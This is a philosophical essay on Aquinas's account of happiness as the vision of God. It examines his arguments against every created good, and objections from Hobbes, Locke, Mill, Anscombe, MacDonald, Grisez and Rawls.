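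The hedonist's best case is simple bodily pleasure. It is hard to say what is good about an ordinary warm bath apart from how it feels. Aquinas might say that warmth suits the human body, but a man with no feeling in his skin would get the same warmth and miss what most people take a bath for. An artificial sweetener also tastes pleasant without providing nourishment. In such cases the pleasure seems to be most of the good, and not a response to another good the person already has. Aquinas could admit this and still deny that bodily pleasure is happiness, but he would then rely on the argument from missing goods rather than on the claim that delight always follows from another good.

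## The argument against every created good

Aquinas rejects the two remaining candidates. In article 7 he argues that no good of the soul, such as knowledge or virtue, could make a person happy, and in article 8 that nothing God has created could.

### Goods of the soul

An objector in article 7 uses Aquinas's method against him. The objector divides human goods into external goods, goods of the body and goods of the soul, and argues that because Aquinas has already rejected the first two, happiness must consist in goods of the soul.

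Aquinas distinguishes a thing from its attainment. He agrees that the attainment is in the soul, whether it is seeing God or, as Stenberg argues in *Perfect Happiness* (2025), seeing and enjoying God together, but he holds that the thing attained is outside the soul. When an astronomer sees a comet, for example, the seeing is in her even though the comet is millions of miles away.

Aquinas then argues that the soul cannot be the thing it seeks.

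1. The soul, considered in itself, is in potentiality. It is able to know and to be virtuous, but it does not start out knowing anything or having any virtue.
2. Whatever is in potentiality exists for the sake of its fulfilment.
3. The last end does not exist for the sake of anything further.
4. So the soul is not its own last end.

This is plausible, since few people would call a mind that had never thought about anything the complete human good. But a wise and just woman who is thinking and acting well has already fulfilled much of her potentiality. Aquinas therefore gives a separate reason why no ability, disposition or act of the soul can be the last end. He says the will is directed at the universal good, while any good in the soul is only a share of goodness, and so partial. This is the argument of article 8 in brief. His case against knowledge and virtue, which Aristotle would have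 thought much better candidates than money, depends entirely on this argument.

Another objector argues from self-love. We love a friend more than the money we want her to have, so each of us loves himself more than the good things he wants for himself. But people love happiness above all, so happiness must be some good of their own. Aquinas replies that "love" has two senses here. People love happiness as the good they most want, and they love themselves as the people they want it for. Similarly, a father who wants an education for his daughter loves the education as the thing he wants and loves her as the person he wants it for. These are different kinds of love, so it makes little sense to ask which he loves more.

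### From desire to God

The argument of article 8 is short.

1. Happiness satisfies desire completely, since otherwise it would not be the last end.
2. The object of the human will is the universal good.
3. So only the universal good can satisfy the will completely.
4. Every creature has only a share of goodness.
5. So the universal good is not in any creature, but only in God.
6. So happiness consists in God alone.

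Aquinas supports the second premise by comparing the will with the intellect. The intellect can consider any truth, and the will can want anything that a person thinks of as good.

The fourth premise is about what Aquinas calls participation. A poker in a fire gets its heat from the fire and has only a limited amount of it. Aquinas thinks creatures have goodness in a similar way. A violin has the goodness of a violin but not that of a meal, whereas God is goodness itself. Aquinas does not defend this premise in article 8, but he notes in the prologue to the second part of the *Summa Theologiae* that he has already written about God in the first part.

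One objection is that people naturally want only what they have the capacity for, and no one has the capacity for a good greater than all creation. Aquinas replies that people can know and love something infinite, even though whatever is in them is finite.

But her view of the mountains is still limited, and she might want a better one. Aquinas discusses a similar case in question 4, where dead saints already see God but still want their bodies back. He says their desire is completely at rest as regards what they desire, because God is enough for them, but not on their own side, because they do not yet possess God in every way they would like. When they regain their bodies, their happiness grows in extent but not in intensity.

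The first premise therefore means that nothing is missing from the good a happy person has found, not that she has no wishes left. This reading makes the premise more believable, but it also lets a critic ask why a contented woman's remaining wishes on earth should count against her happiness if a saint can be happy and still wish for something.

### All the goods together

The earlier articles show at most that each good fails by itself, not that all of them together would fail. One €10 note will not pay a €100 bill, but ten will. Boethius defines happiness as a state made perfect by bringing all good things together, which readily suggests this objection.

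Suppose that Dr Marsh, who closed the infected well, has enough money, good health, some influence on the council, loyal friends, many pleasures, wide learning and a just character, as well as her medal and her fame. The argument from missing goods worked against the banker because he lacked health and against the general because he lacked friends, but Marsh has both. Bad people can be rich, but no bad person can have everything Marsh has, because it includes virtue. Although she wants her money for the sake of other things, she does not want the whole collection for the sake of anything else.

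Aquinas can reject each good on the grounds that a person might have it and still lack another. To reject the whole collection on the same grounds, he would have to name a human good that it leaves out, but a complete collection would include every human good.

Aquinas can still object that Marsh will lose it all. Wang (2007), in *Aquinas on Human Happiness and the Natural Desire for God*, draws attention to this argument in question 5. Because earthly goods do not last, we either fear losing them or grieve because we know we shall. Even the best activity has to stop when we sleep. Wang considers the reply that a much better society might get rid of ignorance and disease, but answers that any life in time is incomplete. This is a good reason to deny that Marsh is perfectly happy. But the argument concerns how long she has her goods and how steadily she can enjoy them, not the goods themselves,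 so Aquinas would need another argument if she could keep them for ever.

Aquinas comes closest to discussing the combination in article 8, where an objector argues that human happiness must consist in the universe as a whole, because a part exists for the sake of the whole and a human being is part of the universe. Aquinas replies that this would follow only if the whole did not itself exist for something further. A violinist is part of an orchestra, but the orchestra exists to make music, so her goal as a member is the music. Similarly, Aquinas says, the universe and the human beings in it exist for the sake of God.

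The reply answers the objector but not Marsh. She claims that a person who had every created good would have enough, not that she exists for the sake of the universe.

Aquinas answers her in his next reply, where he says that the good in an angel, or even in the whole universe, is finite. If each of Marsh's nine goods were worth 10 units, they would total 90, and nine more would bring the total to 180. If only an infinite good can satisfy her, no finite total is enough. Even if she lived forever and gained new goods every year, she would have received only a finite amount by any given date.

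The numbers are only an illustration, because Aquinas thinks of God as the source of whatever is good in creatures, not as a very large quantity of it. In question 4 he says that the blessed will possess in God all the good there is in food or money, though they will have neither. On his view, food is good for animal life, which the blessed no longer lead. He therefore reads the Bible's promises of feasts, treasure and kingdoms as metaphors. The food and drink stand for delight, the riches for God being enough, and the kingdom for union with God.

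The same reasoning covers goods that Aquinas left out. Question 2 has no article on friends, children or works of art, though the objector's division into external goods, goods of the body and goods of the soul presumably includes them. *The Six Kinds of Goods in Thomas Aquinas's Treatise on Happiness* points out that he also recognises an "intermediate" kind of good above human beings. This explains the suggestion in article 8 that happiness might lie in reaching the angels. Aquinas replies that human beings at their best resemble angels but do not come to rest in them, because angels too find their happiness in God.

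Aquinas's answers about the combination of these goods, the universe, and the goods his list omits therefore all depend on the claim that nothing finite can satisfy the human will.

### Any good and unlimited good

Aquinas supports that claim by saying that the will's object is the universal good. This could mean that a person can want anything she sees as good, or that she wants a good without limits. The first meaning is easy to accept, but the argument requires the second.

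Being able to want any good is compatible with being satisfied by a few. Someone who can enjoy any kind of music, for example, does not need to hear all of it, or to hear an infinitely good symphony, to be satisfied.

The translations differ here. The older English version, online as *First Part of the Second Part*, has "the universal good", which sounds like the name of a particular thing. The translation in *Thomas Aquinas on Happiness* has "what is universally good". In question 4 Aquinas says that people who do not see God love whatever they love "under the common notion of good". This describes how people want things. A man who wants a bicycle wants it because he thinks it would be good to have, but it does not follow that he really wants something with the goodness of all possible bicycles, let alone the goodness of God.

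Aquinas has a better argument than the one he gives in article 8. A person can think about goodness in general, so she can see that any finite good leaves something out, and she can therefore always want more. Wang finds evidence of this in our curiosity, which produces new questions as fast as we answer the old ones, and in the way people lose interest in things once they have them. He concludes that our understanding and desire are literally unlimited.

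But someone can be capable of wanting more without actually wanting it. A man may know that there are better views than the one from his garden and have no wish to see them. A desire can also go on forever without being a desire for something infinite. Aquinas makes this distinction himself when he discusses hunger, which always comes back but is never a hunger for an infinite meal. Curiosity may be similar. A scientist can want to answer one question after another all her life without ever wanting a single answer to everything.

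Aquinas would say that she does want such an answer, whether or not she realises it. In article 8 of question 3 he argues that someone who knows an effect naturally wants to know its cause, and will not be satisfied until she understands what the first cause is. This describes some people well, but others lose interest much earlier. He has to say that they naturally want something without feeling the desire for it. He can say this because he thinks people can be wrong about their last end. But he then needs an account of what human nature is for, and cannot rely on what people notice about their own desires.

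### Whether a natural desire can be in vain

If people do want unlimited good, Aquinas thinks it must be possible for them to get it, because a natural desire cannot be in vain. Brown (1981), in *St. Thomas, the Philosophers and Felicity*, traces this principle to Aristotle, who said that nature does nothing in vain and does not fail to provide what is necessary. In the *Summa contra Gentiles* Aquinas argues that a thing exists in vain if it cannot reach the end for which it exists. If happiness were out of reach, human beings would exist in vain, and he thinks that is impossible.

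Wang explains that this seemed obvious to Aquinas because, on Aristotle's view of nature, a desire is a tendency towards whatever would complete the thing that has it, and a tendency towards something impossible would not really be a tendency. The principle implies only that somebody could fulfil the desire. Hunger, for example, shows that food exists, although people still starve.

But hunger is a favourable example. People want to go on living for ever, as Aquinas says in question 5, and anyone who does not believe in an afterlife will think this desire is in vain. Restlessness could also be useful even if nothing ever ended it, since ancestors who always wanted a little more than they had may have stored more food and survived more winters. The principle is much easier to accept for someone who already believes God made human nature for a purpose.

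Wang wants to use our infinite desire as evidence of God, who he says must exist if that desire is not to be in vain. Aquinas is more cautious in a passage that Wang quotes. He says that everyone naturally wants happiness and so has a vague knowledge of God, but that this is not the same as knowing that God exists. Similarly, a man who sees somebody coming down the road does not know that Peter is coming, even if it is Peter. Aquinas adds that many people think the happiness they want consists in riches or pleasure.

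Aquinas also holds that no creature can see God by its own natural powers, so human beings have a natural desire that nature cannot fulfil. Many of his followers have found this hard to accept. According to *Thomas Aquinas's Political Science* (2024), the commentator Cajetan (1469–1534) held that natural desire extends only to what we can attain naturally. Lawrence Feingold and Steven Long defend a similar view today. On their reading, human nature is fulfilled by the knowledge and love of God that a philosopher can have in this life, together with moral virtue. The article objects that, for Aquinas, the intellect is not complete until it knows what God is, and no philosopher knows that. This seems to be the right reading of Aquinas, though it makes his position harder to defend.

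Aquinas answers the difficulty with a comparison. Nature gave other animals fur and claws, but gave human beings reason and hands to make clothes and weapons. Similarly, it did not give them the means to reach happiness, but gave them free will, with which they can turn to God, who can make them happy. He quotes Aristotle's remark that what we can do through our friends we can in a sense do ourselves. The comparison helps, but a person who asks a friend for help depends on the friend in a way that someone making a coat from wool, who can be fairly sure of success, does not.

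### Philosophy or faith

Wang thinks the argument is philosophical. Aquinas quotes a psalm in article 8, but he does not use it as a premise. Brown partly agrees. He thinks the pagan philosophers could have worked out that human beings are capable of seeing God, though not what it would be like. None of them did, and in Brown's view only faith gives confidence that it will happen. He also doubts that anyone can extract a purely philosophical account of the human goal from the *Summa contra Gentiles* without distorting it.

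Leo Strauss and Denis Bradley thought the consequences were more serious. If Aquinas judges every other good by how it leads to the vision of God, and people know about that vision only through revelation, then all of his ethics is theology.

In article 8, at least, Aquinas argues only that nothing but God could satisfy us completely, a claim philosophers can discuss without appealing to Scripture. Whether anyone will ever see God is a separate question, and his philosophical case there is only as strong as the principle about natural desire. Some Catholic philosophers reject even the claim in article 8, including Germain Grisez, who denied that God alone is the last end.

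### What is left without article 8

A reader who rejects article 8 can still agree that money is a means to something else, that honour and fame respond to a good the person already has, that people can misuse power, and that an illusion can delight someone, since none of these points depends on the universal good. But she can no longer say that all the created goods together would not be enough, and she loses most of the argument against knowledge and virtue. She might conclude that the complete human good is a collection like Dr Marsh's, with each thing in its proper place.

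She would then have to say what decides the proper place of each, if not the vision of God. *Thomas Aquinas's Political Science* answers this question, and also Strauss and Bradley, by saying that Aquinas can compare earthly goods by how nearly each fits the general description of happiness. Happiness should, for example, be continuous, self-sufficient and delightful, and leave nothing further to do. By these standards the contemplation of truth comes first, because a person can keep it up longer than other activities and needs little equipment for it. Moral virtue comes second, because a just man needs other people to be just to, and a statesman works for a peace that gives people time to think. Brachtendorf (2016) also reads Aquinas as building an ethics that begins from human happiness rather than the hereafter.

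This ranking depends on the description of happiness, not on revelation. The article takes two further marks of happiness from Aquinas, that it concerns the highest object, which is God, and that human beings share it with angels. A reader who doubts that angels exist will want to drop the second. Someone who thinks happiness should include helping other people will not see it as an advantage that contemplation needs so little company.

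### Body, possessions and friends

Aquinas gives lesser goods a definite place in the imperfect happiness of this life. Deal Hudson notes that Aquinas mostly repeats Aristotle here, and finds it surprising that he discusses earthly happiness at all, given how suspicious of it Augustine's followers were. In a reply in question 3 (*Summa Th. I-II EN Qu.3 a.3*), Aquinas limits the goods that imperfect happiness requires to those sufficient for the best activity of this life.

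In the last four articles of question 4, Aquinas distinguishes what makes a thing what it is from what makes it better, and applies this distinction to the body, possessions and friends. A human being must have a soul, for example, while good looks and a quick mind are good to have but not essential. The body is necessary for happiness in this life, but in heaven it only makes happiness better.

Possessions are necessary in this life as instruments, but they are not part of happiness. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, later claimed that money and fame can become parts of happiness. How much a person needs depends on what she does. A scholar needs food, a room and some books. Someone who leads an active life needs more, because she must have money to give it away. By the same reasoning, power can also be a necessary instrument, since a judge needs the power of her office to do justice. In heaven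 nobody needs any of these things.

Aquinas rates friends more highly than money. He says a happy person needs friends so that she can do good to them, enjoy seeing them do good, and have their help in doing good herself, in study as well as in active work. She does not need them for what she can get out of them, or for pleasure, since she already enjoys acting well. Friends are therefore much closer to the activity of happiness than money is, since money cannot be the object of her generosity.

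Aquinas says that a soul enjoying God in heaven would be happy even if no other soul existed. If there are others, it will love them because it loves God, and their company will make its happiness better. A widow who hopes to see her husband again may find this a little cold. Aquinas does not deny that she will be glad to see him, but he thinks she could be happy without him.

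## Objections from Hobbes, Locke and Mill, 1651 to 1861

Aquinas assumes that there is a complete human good, and that when people disagree about what it is, some of them must be wrong. Later philosophers questioned both assumptions. Hobbes and Locke were mainly attacking the ancient philosophers, but their objections also apply to Aquinas.

### Hobbes on desire without end

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes denies that there is any ultimate aim or greatest good of the kind the old moral philosophers wrote about. He describes happiness in this life, which he calls felicity, as "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another", in which getting the first thing only opens the way to the next. He denies that it consists in the rest of a satisfied mind.

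Hobbes gives two reasons. The first is that someone whose desires had ended could no more live than someone whose senses had stopped working. The second is that people want not only to enjoy a thing once but also to be sure of getting what they will want later, so they have to protect each gain with another.

The second reason explains his remark that all people have a restless desire for "power after power" until they die. Even a man who would be content with moderate power can't be sure of keeping it unless he gets more, so Hobbes does not think the desire always comes from greed. For example, two neighbouring dukes might want soldiers only for protection, and each might feel safe only with a tenth more than the other. If the first has 1,000, the second wants 1,100. The first then wants 1,210, and the second 1,331.

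Aquinas traced unlimited desire to people who treat a means as an end. Hobbes found another cause, which Aquinas does not consider in article 1. Two rival dukes, for example, may want soldiers only as a means to safety, but there is still no limit to how many they want, because each one's safety depends on having more than the other.

In an earlier book, *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic*, Hobbes observes that people's appetites grow as they gain riches and honours, and that those who reach the top in one kind of power start on another. His examples include the emperors Nero, who turned to music and poetry, and Commodus, who fought as a gladiator. Others, he says, have to find some game or business to occupy them, and people rightly complain when they do not know what to do. Aquinas could have used these examples in article 1, where he says that people despise riches once they have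 them. But Hobbes concludes that felicity lies in prospering, not in having prospered.

### Whether desire has a destination

Hobbes and Aquinas agree about how people behave but disagree about what desire is for. Aquinas thinks people desire a good that would complete them, so if nothing on earth satisfies that desire, the good must lie elsewhere. Hobbes thinks desire is part of being alive, like breathing, so there is no reason to look for a good that would end it.

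Hobbes and Aquinas differ in the same way about curiosity. Later in the chapter, Hobbes says that curiosity leads people from an effect to its cause, and then to the cause of that cause, until they reach an eternal cause, which they call God. This is close to Aquinas's argument in question 3 that the mind cannot rest until it sees what the first cause is. But Hobbes compares people's knowledge of God to that of a man born blind, who can feel the heat of a fire and work out that something is there, but cannot imagine what it looks like. He does not infer that people will ever see more. Aquinas agrees that they cannot see God's essence in this life, but he thinks their curiosity shows that they are made to see it.

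A follower of Aquinas might begin by arguing that a chain of goals has to stop somewhere. This would refute Hobbes if he meant that everything is merely a means to something later, but he need not mean that. A woman may want her breakfast, then a walk, then an hour with a novel, each for its own sake. Aquinas allows a series like this to go on for ever, because its ends just happen to follow one another. He says in question 1 that an infinite series of ends is impossible only when each depends on another.

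A more promising argument is that Hobbes has a last end of his own. In the same chapter he says that all voluntary actions aim at getting and securing a contented life, and that people differ only in how they pursue it. Aquinas similarly holds that everyone wants to be fulfilled but people disagree about where fulfilment lies. Tucker (2016), in *Diversity and Felicity*, also reads Hobbes as seeking human felicity while recognising that people's goods are many. But this gives Hobbes only a general aim. Aquinas requires the last end to leave nothing further to desire, whereas in Hobbes's contented life people keep wanting things and mostly get them.

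The Thomist can also answer Hobbes's claim that nobody could live without desires. For Aquinas, rest includes activity. A woman who climbs a hill to see the sea stops climbing at the top, but then she looks at the sea, which is what she came to do. In the same way, the blessed stop looking for anything else, but they still see God and delight in what they see. Hobbes's own word for this is love. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* he says that love and desire are the same thing, except that we usually speak of love when the object is present and of desire when it is absent.

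Hobbes could reply that the woman on the hill still wants to go on looking, and worries that it might rain. Aquinas would agree, since he makes an exception only for the vision of God. They disagree less than they seem to, because Hobbes says he is describing the felicity of this life.

The Thomist reply therefore shows that a mind could be both satisfied and alive, but not that human beings are made for such a state. To show that, Aquinas needs the principle that a natural desire cannot be in vain, and Hobbes's account of desire gives no reason to accept it.

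### Apples, plums and nuts

In *An Essay*, Book II, Chapter XXI, while discussing what moves the will, Locke explains why people who all want happiness live so differently. He says the old philosophers asked in vain whether the highest good was riches, bodily delights, virtue or contemplation, and might as well have formed rival schools over whether apples, plums or nuts taste best. In his view, riches and glory will not please everybody, any more than cheese or lobster will.

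Locke's argument has four steps.

1. A thing is good for a person if it tends to give her pleasure or spare her pain.
2. So her greatest happiness consists in having what pleases her most and avoiding what troubles her.
3. Different things please different people most.
4. So there is no one thing in which everyone's greatest happiness consists.

Aquinas accepts the third step, as his comparison with wine and honey shows. He rejects the first, because he thinks a person can take pleasure in something that only seems good. Locke denies that this can happen with present pleasures. He says a pleasure is exactly as great as it feels, so while it lasts the apparent good and the real good are the same. His conclusion therefore depends on his view of what goodness is, and the variety of tastes alone would not establish it.

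Aquinas had considered a similar idea about knowledge. In the first part of the *Summa Theologica*, he argued that if taste perceived only its own impressions, a healthy man who found honey sweet and a sick man who found it bitter would both be right, and so would everyone else about everything. Locke can accept part of this, since honey may please one man and disgust another without their reports conflicting. The reports conflict only if "honey is good" means more than "honey pleases me", and Locke and Aquinas disagree about whether it does.

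Locke illustrates his view with a doctor who tells a patient with sore eyes that wine is good for him if he enjoys it more than seeing, and bad for him if he doesn't. Locke thinks the doctor is right. Aquinas would say that going blind is bad for the patient even if he doesn't mind it. Most of us would at least suspect that the patient had not thought very hard about blindness. Locke could suspect this too, because he believes that people constantly underrate future pains. He says nobody would drink if a hangover came with the first sip. But if the patient has judged the future correctly and still prefers the wine, Locke has to say that he is making no mistake.

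### What could show that a taste is healthy

To answer Locke, Aquinas needs a way to tell a healthy taste for goods from an unhealthy one. He can't go by what most people like, since he thinks most people are foolish about goods.

Aquinas might rely on discernment instead. In question 1, he refers to the person with the "best taste", which suggests a connoisseur and not merely someone without a fever. *Aquinas sense pleasure and the state of grace* takes him to be praising people with a discerning sweet tooth, and to be hinting that a taste for God is a similar kind of excellence. But a connoisseur might identify the vineyard of every wine in a blind tasting and still like the cheapest, sweetest one best. Likewise, a man may be very good at telling friends from flatterers and still prefer the flatterers.

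A better test would look at what a taste leads to. An appetite is healthy partly because it leads us to eat things that nourish us, and we can find out what nourishes us without asking what we like. Similarly, a taste for goods might be healthy if it led a person to develop human abilities, such as understanding things and loving other people. This test would count against a taste for a drug that left a man unable to do either, even if he never regretted taking it. Locke could object that the test assumes these abilities are worth having apart from the pleasure they bring. Aquinas would answer from his account of human nature, so the test depends on how sound that account is.

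Even if we accept the test, it may not identify a single best life. A doctor can say that sand is not food without being able to say whether apples are better than plums. A scholar's life and a carpenter's might both pass the test while a drug-taker's fails. Aquinas can therefore use the test to answer Locke, but this answer does not show that one good is highest.

Locke also concedes more than the comparison with fruit suggests. He says that fashion and bad education corrupt people's palates, and that people ought to correct them, since they can learn by practice to like what is good for them, including virtue. He limits the comparison to this life. If there is nothing after death, he thinks, it makes sense to eat and drink and enjoy whatever we like. But he believes there may well be a heaven that will suit every palate, and that anybody who gives it up for a few pleasures now has judged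 badly.

A Thomist can fairly say that Locke did not think all tastes were equally good. But Locke considered a taste corrupt if it deprived a person of pleasure in the long run, above all after death. A reader who doesn't believe in an afterlife can therefore accept Locke's argument without his limit on which tastes are good. Pointing out Locke's concessions does not answer that reader, so the Thomist has to return to Aquinas's argument that happiness is not delight.

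### People who are content with less

Locke raises another difficulty, which bears on Aquinas's claim that only unlimited good can satisfy the will. Locke had at first assumed, like nearly everyone else, that people are moved by the greatest good they can see. He later decided that they are moved by whatever makes them most uneasy at the time. We can persuade a poor man that it is better to be rich, but as long as he is content he will do nothing about it. A drunkard sees that he is losing his health and money, and when sober he resolves to stop. But at the usual hour he misses his drink and companions and goes back to the tavern.

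For Locke, then, a person can know about a good and lack it without being dissatisfied. He points out that we lack infinitely many degrees of happiness, and would be infinitely miserable if the absence of each one hurt. He thinks a moderate amount of good is enough for most people once nothing is troubling them. People with a steady supply of modest pleasures would, in his view, be content to stay on earth for ever, even though they can't deny that heaven might be much better.

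The Thomist can reply that being content is not the same as having the complete good. Locke partly agrees, since he says that contented people may be wrong about what their happiness requires. This reply protects Aquinas's definition of happiness but weakens one of his arguments. In article 1 of question 2 in the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas takes people's disappointment with what they have as evidence that the highest good lies elsewhere. If contented people also lack the highest good, he can no longer rely on how people feel to find out what is missing.

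### How money becomes part of happiness

Mill's *Utilitarianism*, first published in *Fraser's Magazine* in 1861, defends the view that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. He accepts that people also want other things for their own sake, such as virtue and money, but says that these things have become parts of their happiness.

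Mill uses association to explain how people come to want money for its own sake. A boy learns that coins buy sweets, and later that they buy clothes, train tickets and dinners. He comes to associate money with so many pleasures that the thought of it becomes pleasant too. In time he may want to have money more than he wants to spend it. As an old man he may have lost interest in travel, food and clothes, and care more than ever about his bank balance.

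Mill agrees with Aquinas that money has no original attraction, and compares it to a heap of shiny pebbles. Power and fame seem to give some natural pleasure, but in Mill's view they attract people mainly because they help so much in getting other things. He thinks people also valued virtue first as a means, because it protected them from pain, and then came to love it for itself. He considers this fortunate because acquired pleasures can last longer than primitive ones and fill more of a person's life, and life would be poor without them.

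This psychology need not trouble Aquinas, who had already said that the miser's end is money. It may even help him, because it explains how a sensible person could come to mistake a means for an end. But a Thomist cannot show that the love of money is a mistake by pointing to how it began. A girl may practise the piano only to please her mother and grow up to love music, and nobody would say that she is mistaken. The difference must lie in what is left once the original purpose has gone. The girl still has music to hear and understand, while the miser has only a heap of coins that are no more desirable in themselves than pebbles.

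### Whether wanting a thing for itself is enough

Mill's account faces a problem that does not depend on theology. He says that a person who wants money or power for itself "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy by its mere possession", but thinking that a thing would make one happy does not mean that it will. A politician may want for thirty years to be prime minister, and be miserable from his first week in office. He wanted the office for its own sake, but it was not part of his happiness even in Mill's sense. Mill holds that wanting a thing and finding the idea of it pleasant are the same fact, but even if that is true, the idea can be pleasant when the thing is not.

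So wanting a thing for itself is not enough to make it part of happiness, and Mill should say that the person must also enjoy having it. This fits his remarks on habit. People often keep doing things from habit after they have stopped enjoying them, and he says that what results from habit gives us no reason to think it good in itself. A Thomist can ask why the results of association should be any better. Mill would have to answer that association makes a thing pleasant, and that pleasure makes it good. But Aquinas denies this in article 6, so Mill's defence of money will persuade only those who already agree with him about pleasure.

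Mill has an argument for starting from what people want. He says the only proof that something is visible is that people see it, and likewise the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. But "visible" means that people can see a thing, whereas "desirable", in this argument, has to mean that it is worth wanting. The miser's desire proves that people can want money for itself, which nobody disputed. It may also be some evidence that money is worth wanting, but then we have to decide how much weight a miser's desires deserve, which is the same question as the earlier one about healthy palates.

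Mill claims only that wealth, honour, fame and power can each be part of happiness. Even if he is right, Aquinas can still conclude that none of them is the complete good. But Mill's view does challenge Aquinas's further claim that money contributes to happiness in this life only as a means. A man who enjoys owning money for its own sake would lose that pleasure if he thought of money only as a means. To defend his claim, Aquinas has to say that pleasure in a merely apparent good adds nothing to happiness.

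### Desires that harm other people

Mill admits that the love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to others, while nothing makes him so great a blessing to them as a disinterested love of virtue. He would therefore encourage the love of virtue as much as possible, and accept the other desires only up to the point where they do more harm than good. He compares these desires by their effects on everybody, and does not deny that a harmful desire can be part of the happiness of the person who has it.

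Suppose a governor gets 50 units of pleasure from bullying a province, and its people lose 400. Mill would condemn him because total pleasure falls by 350 units, but Mill would still have to count the 50 as part of the governor's happiness. Aquinas would not count them, because he thinks the only happiness power can bring comes from using it well.

Aquinas and Mill disagree partly because they use "happiness" in different senses. Aquinas means the complete human good, which could hardly be something we have to restrain, and Mill never uses the word that way. But they would also disagree about whether the governor has any reason, for his own sake, to wish he cared less about power, a question that Mill's remark about harm to others does not settle. On Mill's view, he has a reason only if he would get more pleasure from something else or if the bullying is likely to end badly for him. Aquinas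 thinks he has a reason in any case, because being unjust is bad for him whether or not he ever suffers for it.

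## Philosophical disputes since the 1950s

Hobbes thought desire had no final object. In the twentieth century, philosophers raised a narrower doubt about whether the ancient argument for a final object was valid.

### Whether every chain of aims ends in one place

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), accused Aristotle of a simple mistake at the beginning of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People do one thing for the sake of another, and every such chain has to stop somewhere. Aristotle seems to conclude from this that all the chains stop at the same place. Anscombe's husband, the logician Peter Geach, made the same accusation. *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift* (Green 2015) sets out the general form of the mistake, which is to infer from "everything a person does is for the sake of some end" that "there is some one end for the sake of which she does everything".

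1. ∀x ∃y Pxy. For everything she does, there is some end for which she does it.
2. So ∃y ∀x Pxy. There is some end for which she does everything.

The argument is invalid because it swaps the order of "every" and "some". For example, every train finishes its journey at some station, but there is no single station where all trains finish.

Feser (2011) defends Aristotle in *On some alleged quantifier shift fallacies, Part III*, with a comparison borrowed from the philosopher David Oderberg. If every object has some colour, then all objects share the property of being coloured. Similarly, if every pursuit aims at some good, then all pursuits share the aim of getting something good. That argument is valid, but it yields only goodness in general, which is no more a particular good than being coloured is a particular colour.

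Finnis (1985), in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, reads Aristotle as arguing that if there is one end for which we want everything else, it will be the highest good. Aristotle then says, without proving it, that happiness is such an end, and Finnis finds the missing argument in Aquinas. However good a thing is, we can still ask whether having it would satisfy us fully, as a pianist can after giving the best concert of her life.

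Aquinas himself does not commit the fallacy in question 1. In article 4 he asks only whether there is any last end (*aliquis* in the Latin, online as *Quaestio 1*). *Treatise on Beatitude*, a set of notes on the five questions, points out that his argument there shows at most that each act has a last end. He goes on to ask whether one person can have several last ends (article 5) and whether everybody has the same one (article 7), which would have been unnecessary if he had thought that article 4 settled these matters.

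In article 5, Aquinas also adds the premise that everything seeks its own completion. A person's last end must therefore satisfy her whole desire. If she still needs a second thing, the first is not her last end. The conclusion follows, but a critic can reject the premise.

### MacDonald's rational agents

Scott MacDonald defended Aquinas against Anscombe in a 1991 article, which the blog post *Macdonald, Scott* (2010) summarises. MacDonald takes Aquinas to be describing what it is to act rationally, not generalising about how people behave, and restates four of Aquinas's claims accordingly.

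| Aquinas's claim | MacDonald's version |
|---|---|
| Every human action has an end | Every action that comes from deliberation has an end |
| Every human action has a last end | Every fully rational action serves at least one end that the person wants for itself |
| All of one person's actions have the same last end | All the actions of a fully rational person serve one end that would satisfy her completely |
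| All people have the same last end | All fully rational people share that end under a general description |

Limiting the claim to deliberate actions deals with another of Anscombe's objections, that people sometimes do things for no particular reason. A man who drums his fingers on a table has not deliberated about it, so he is not a counterexample.

MacDonald also allows the one end to be a collection of ends. A triathlete can want to swim, cycle and run well, each for its own sake, and also want all three as parts of the life she thinks best. But he argues that a rational person cannot pursue two ends and regard each as completely satisfying, because they would pull her in different directions. His example is Albert Schweitzer, who was drawn to both science and music and had to choose. Yet Schweitzer went on playing Bach after he became a doctor in Africa. MacDonald could say that music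 was then part of a single end that also included medicine. If so, any set of aims that a person fits into one life will count as one end, which is a  claim Hobbes could accept.

Some Thomists doubt that this is what Aquinas meant. Grisez (2008), in *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings*, argues that article 5 is about particular things in which people hope to find their complete good. Aquinas quotes Paul on people whose god is their belly, and gluttons want something more definite than the best life in general. The first objection, as translated in *Whether one man can have several last ends?*, cites Augustine's report that some people placed their last end in pleasure, repose, the gifts of nature and virtue. Aquinas replies that they thought the four made up one perfect good. Grisez is right that neither passage would be relevant if Aquinas were discussing only a general description.

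Even Grisez does not accuse Aquinas of the fallacy. He agrees that the conclusion of article 5 follows from Aquinas's idea of a last end, but rejects that idea because he does not believe human fulfilment can ever be perfect.

### Rawls on dominant ends

In sections 83 and 84 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls considers what a life would be like if one end took precedence over all others. He calls such an end dominant and contrasts it with an inclusive end, such as a plan of life that has room for many aims. A dominant end would make decisions easier, since a person could always choose whatever served it best. One of his examples is Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who taught that we should prefer health to sickness or riches to poverty only so far as this serves God.

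Rawls admits that subordinating every aim to one need not break the rules of rational choice, but he thinks it is irrational, or more likely mad. Human beings have many different aims, and he says that serving only one of them disfigures the self for the sake of system. He objects to hedonism for the same reason, and thinks that someone who wanted pleasant feelings above everything else would be as unbalanced as someone who wanted only power or wealth. So he agrees with Aquinas in rejecting pleasure, power and wealth, three of the candidates in question 2, but he also rejects Aquinas's own candidate.

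A Thomist can answer that God does not compete with other goods the way money does. A man who puts money first has to neglect his friends whenever they cost him more than they bring in. By contrast, Miriam, an invented character in Grisez's article, decided as a girl to live for God's kingdom and came to believe that this meant marrying and having children. When she buys groceries, she is thinking about dinner, which she wants for her family's sake. But she became a wife and mother for the sake of the kingdom, so the shopping serves that end too, and having a single last end has not narrowed her life.

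This answer works better for everyday choices, such as buying groceries, than for martyrdom. If a tyrant made Miriam choose between her faith and her family's safety, her last end would have to take priority. A Thomist should accept this, and can add that we usually admire people who refuse to betray a friend whatever happens to them, and do not think of them as disfigured.

Rawls also points out that the aim of serving God does not determine how a believer should balance her other aims, except where she knows what God wants. Aquinas need not disagree, because he leaves such decisions to practical judgement rather than calculating them from the last end. But then the last end gives less guidance than Aquinas suggests in the prologue, where he calls the goal the rule for whatever leads to it.

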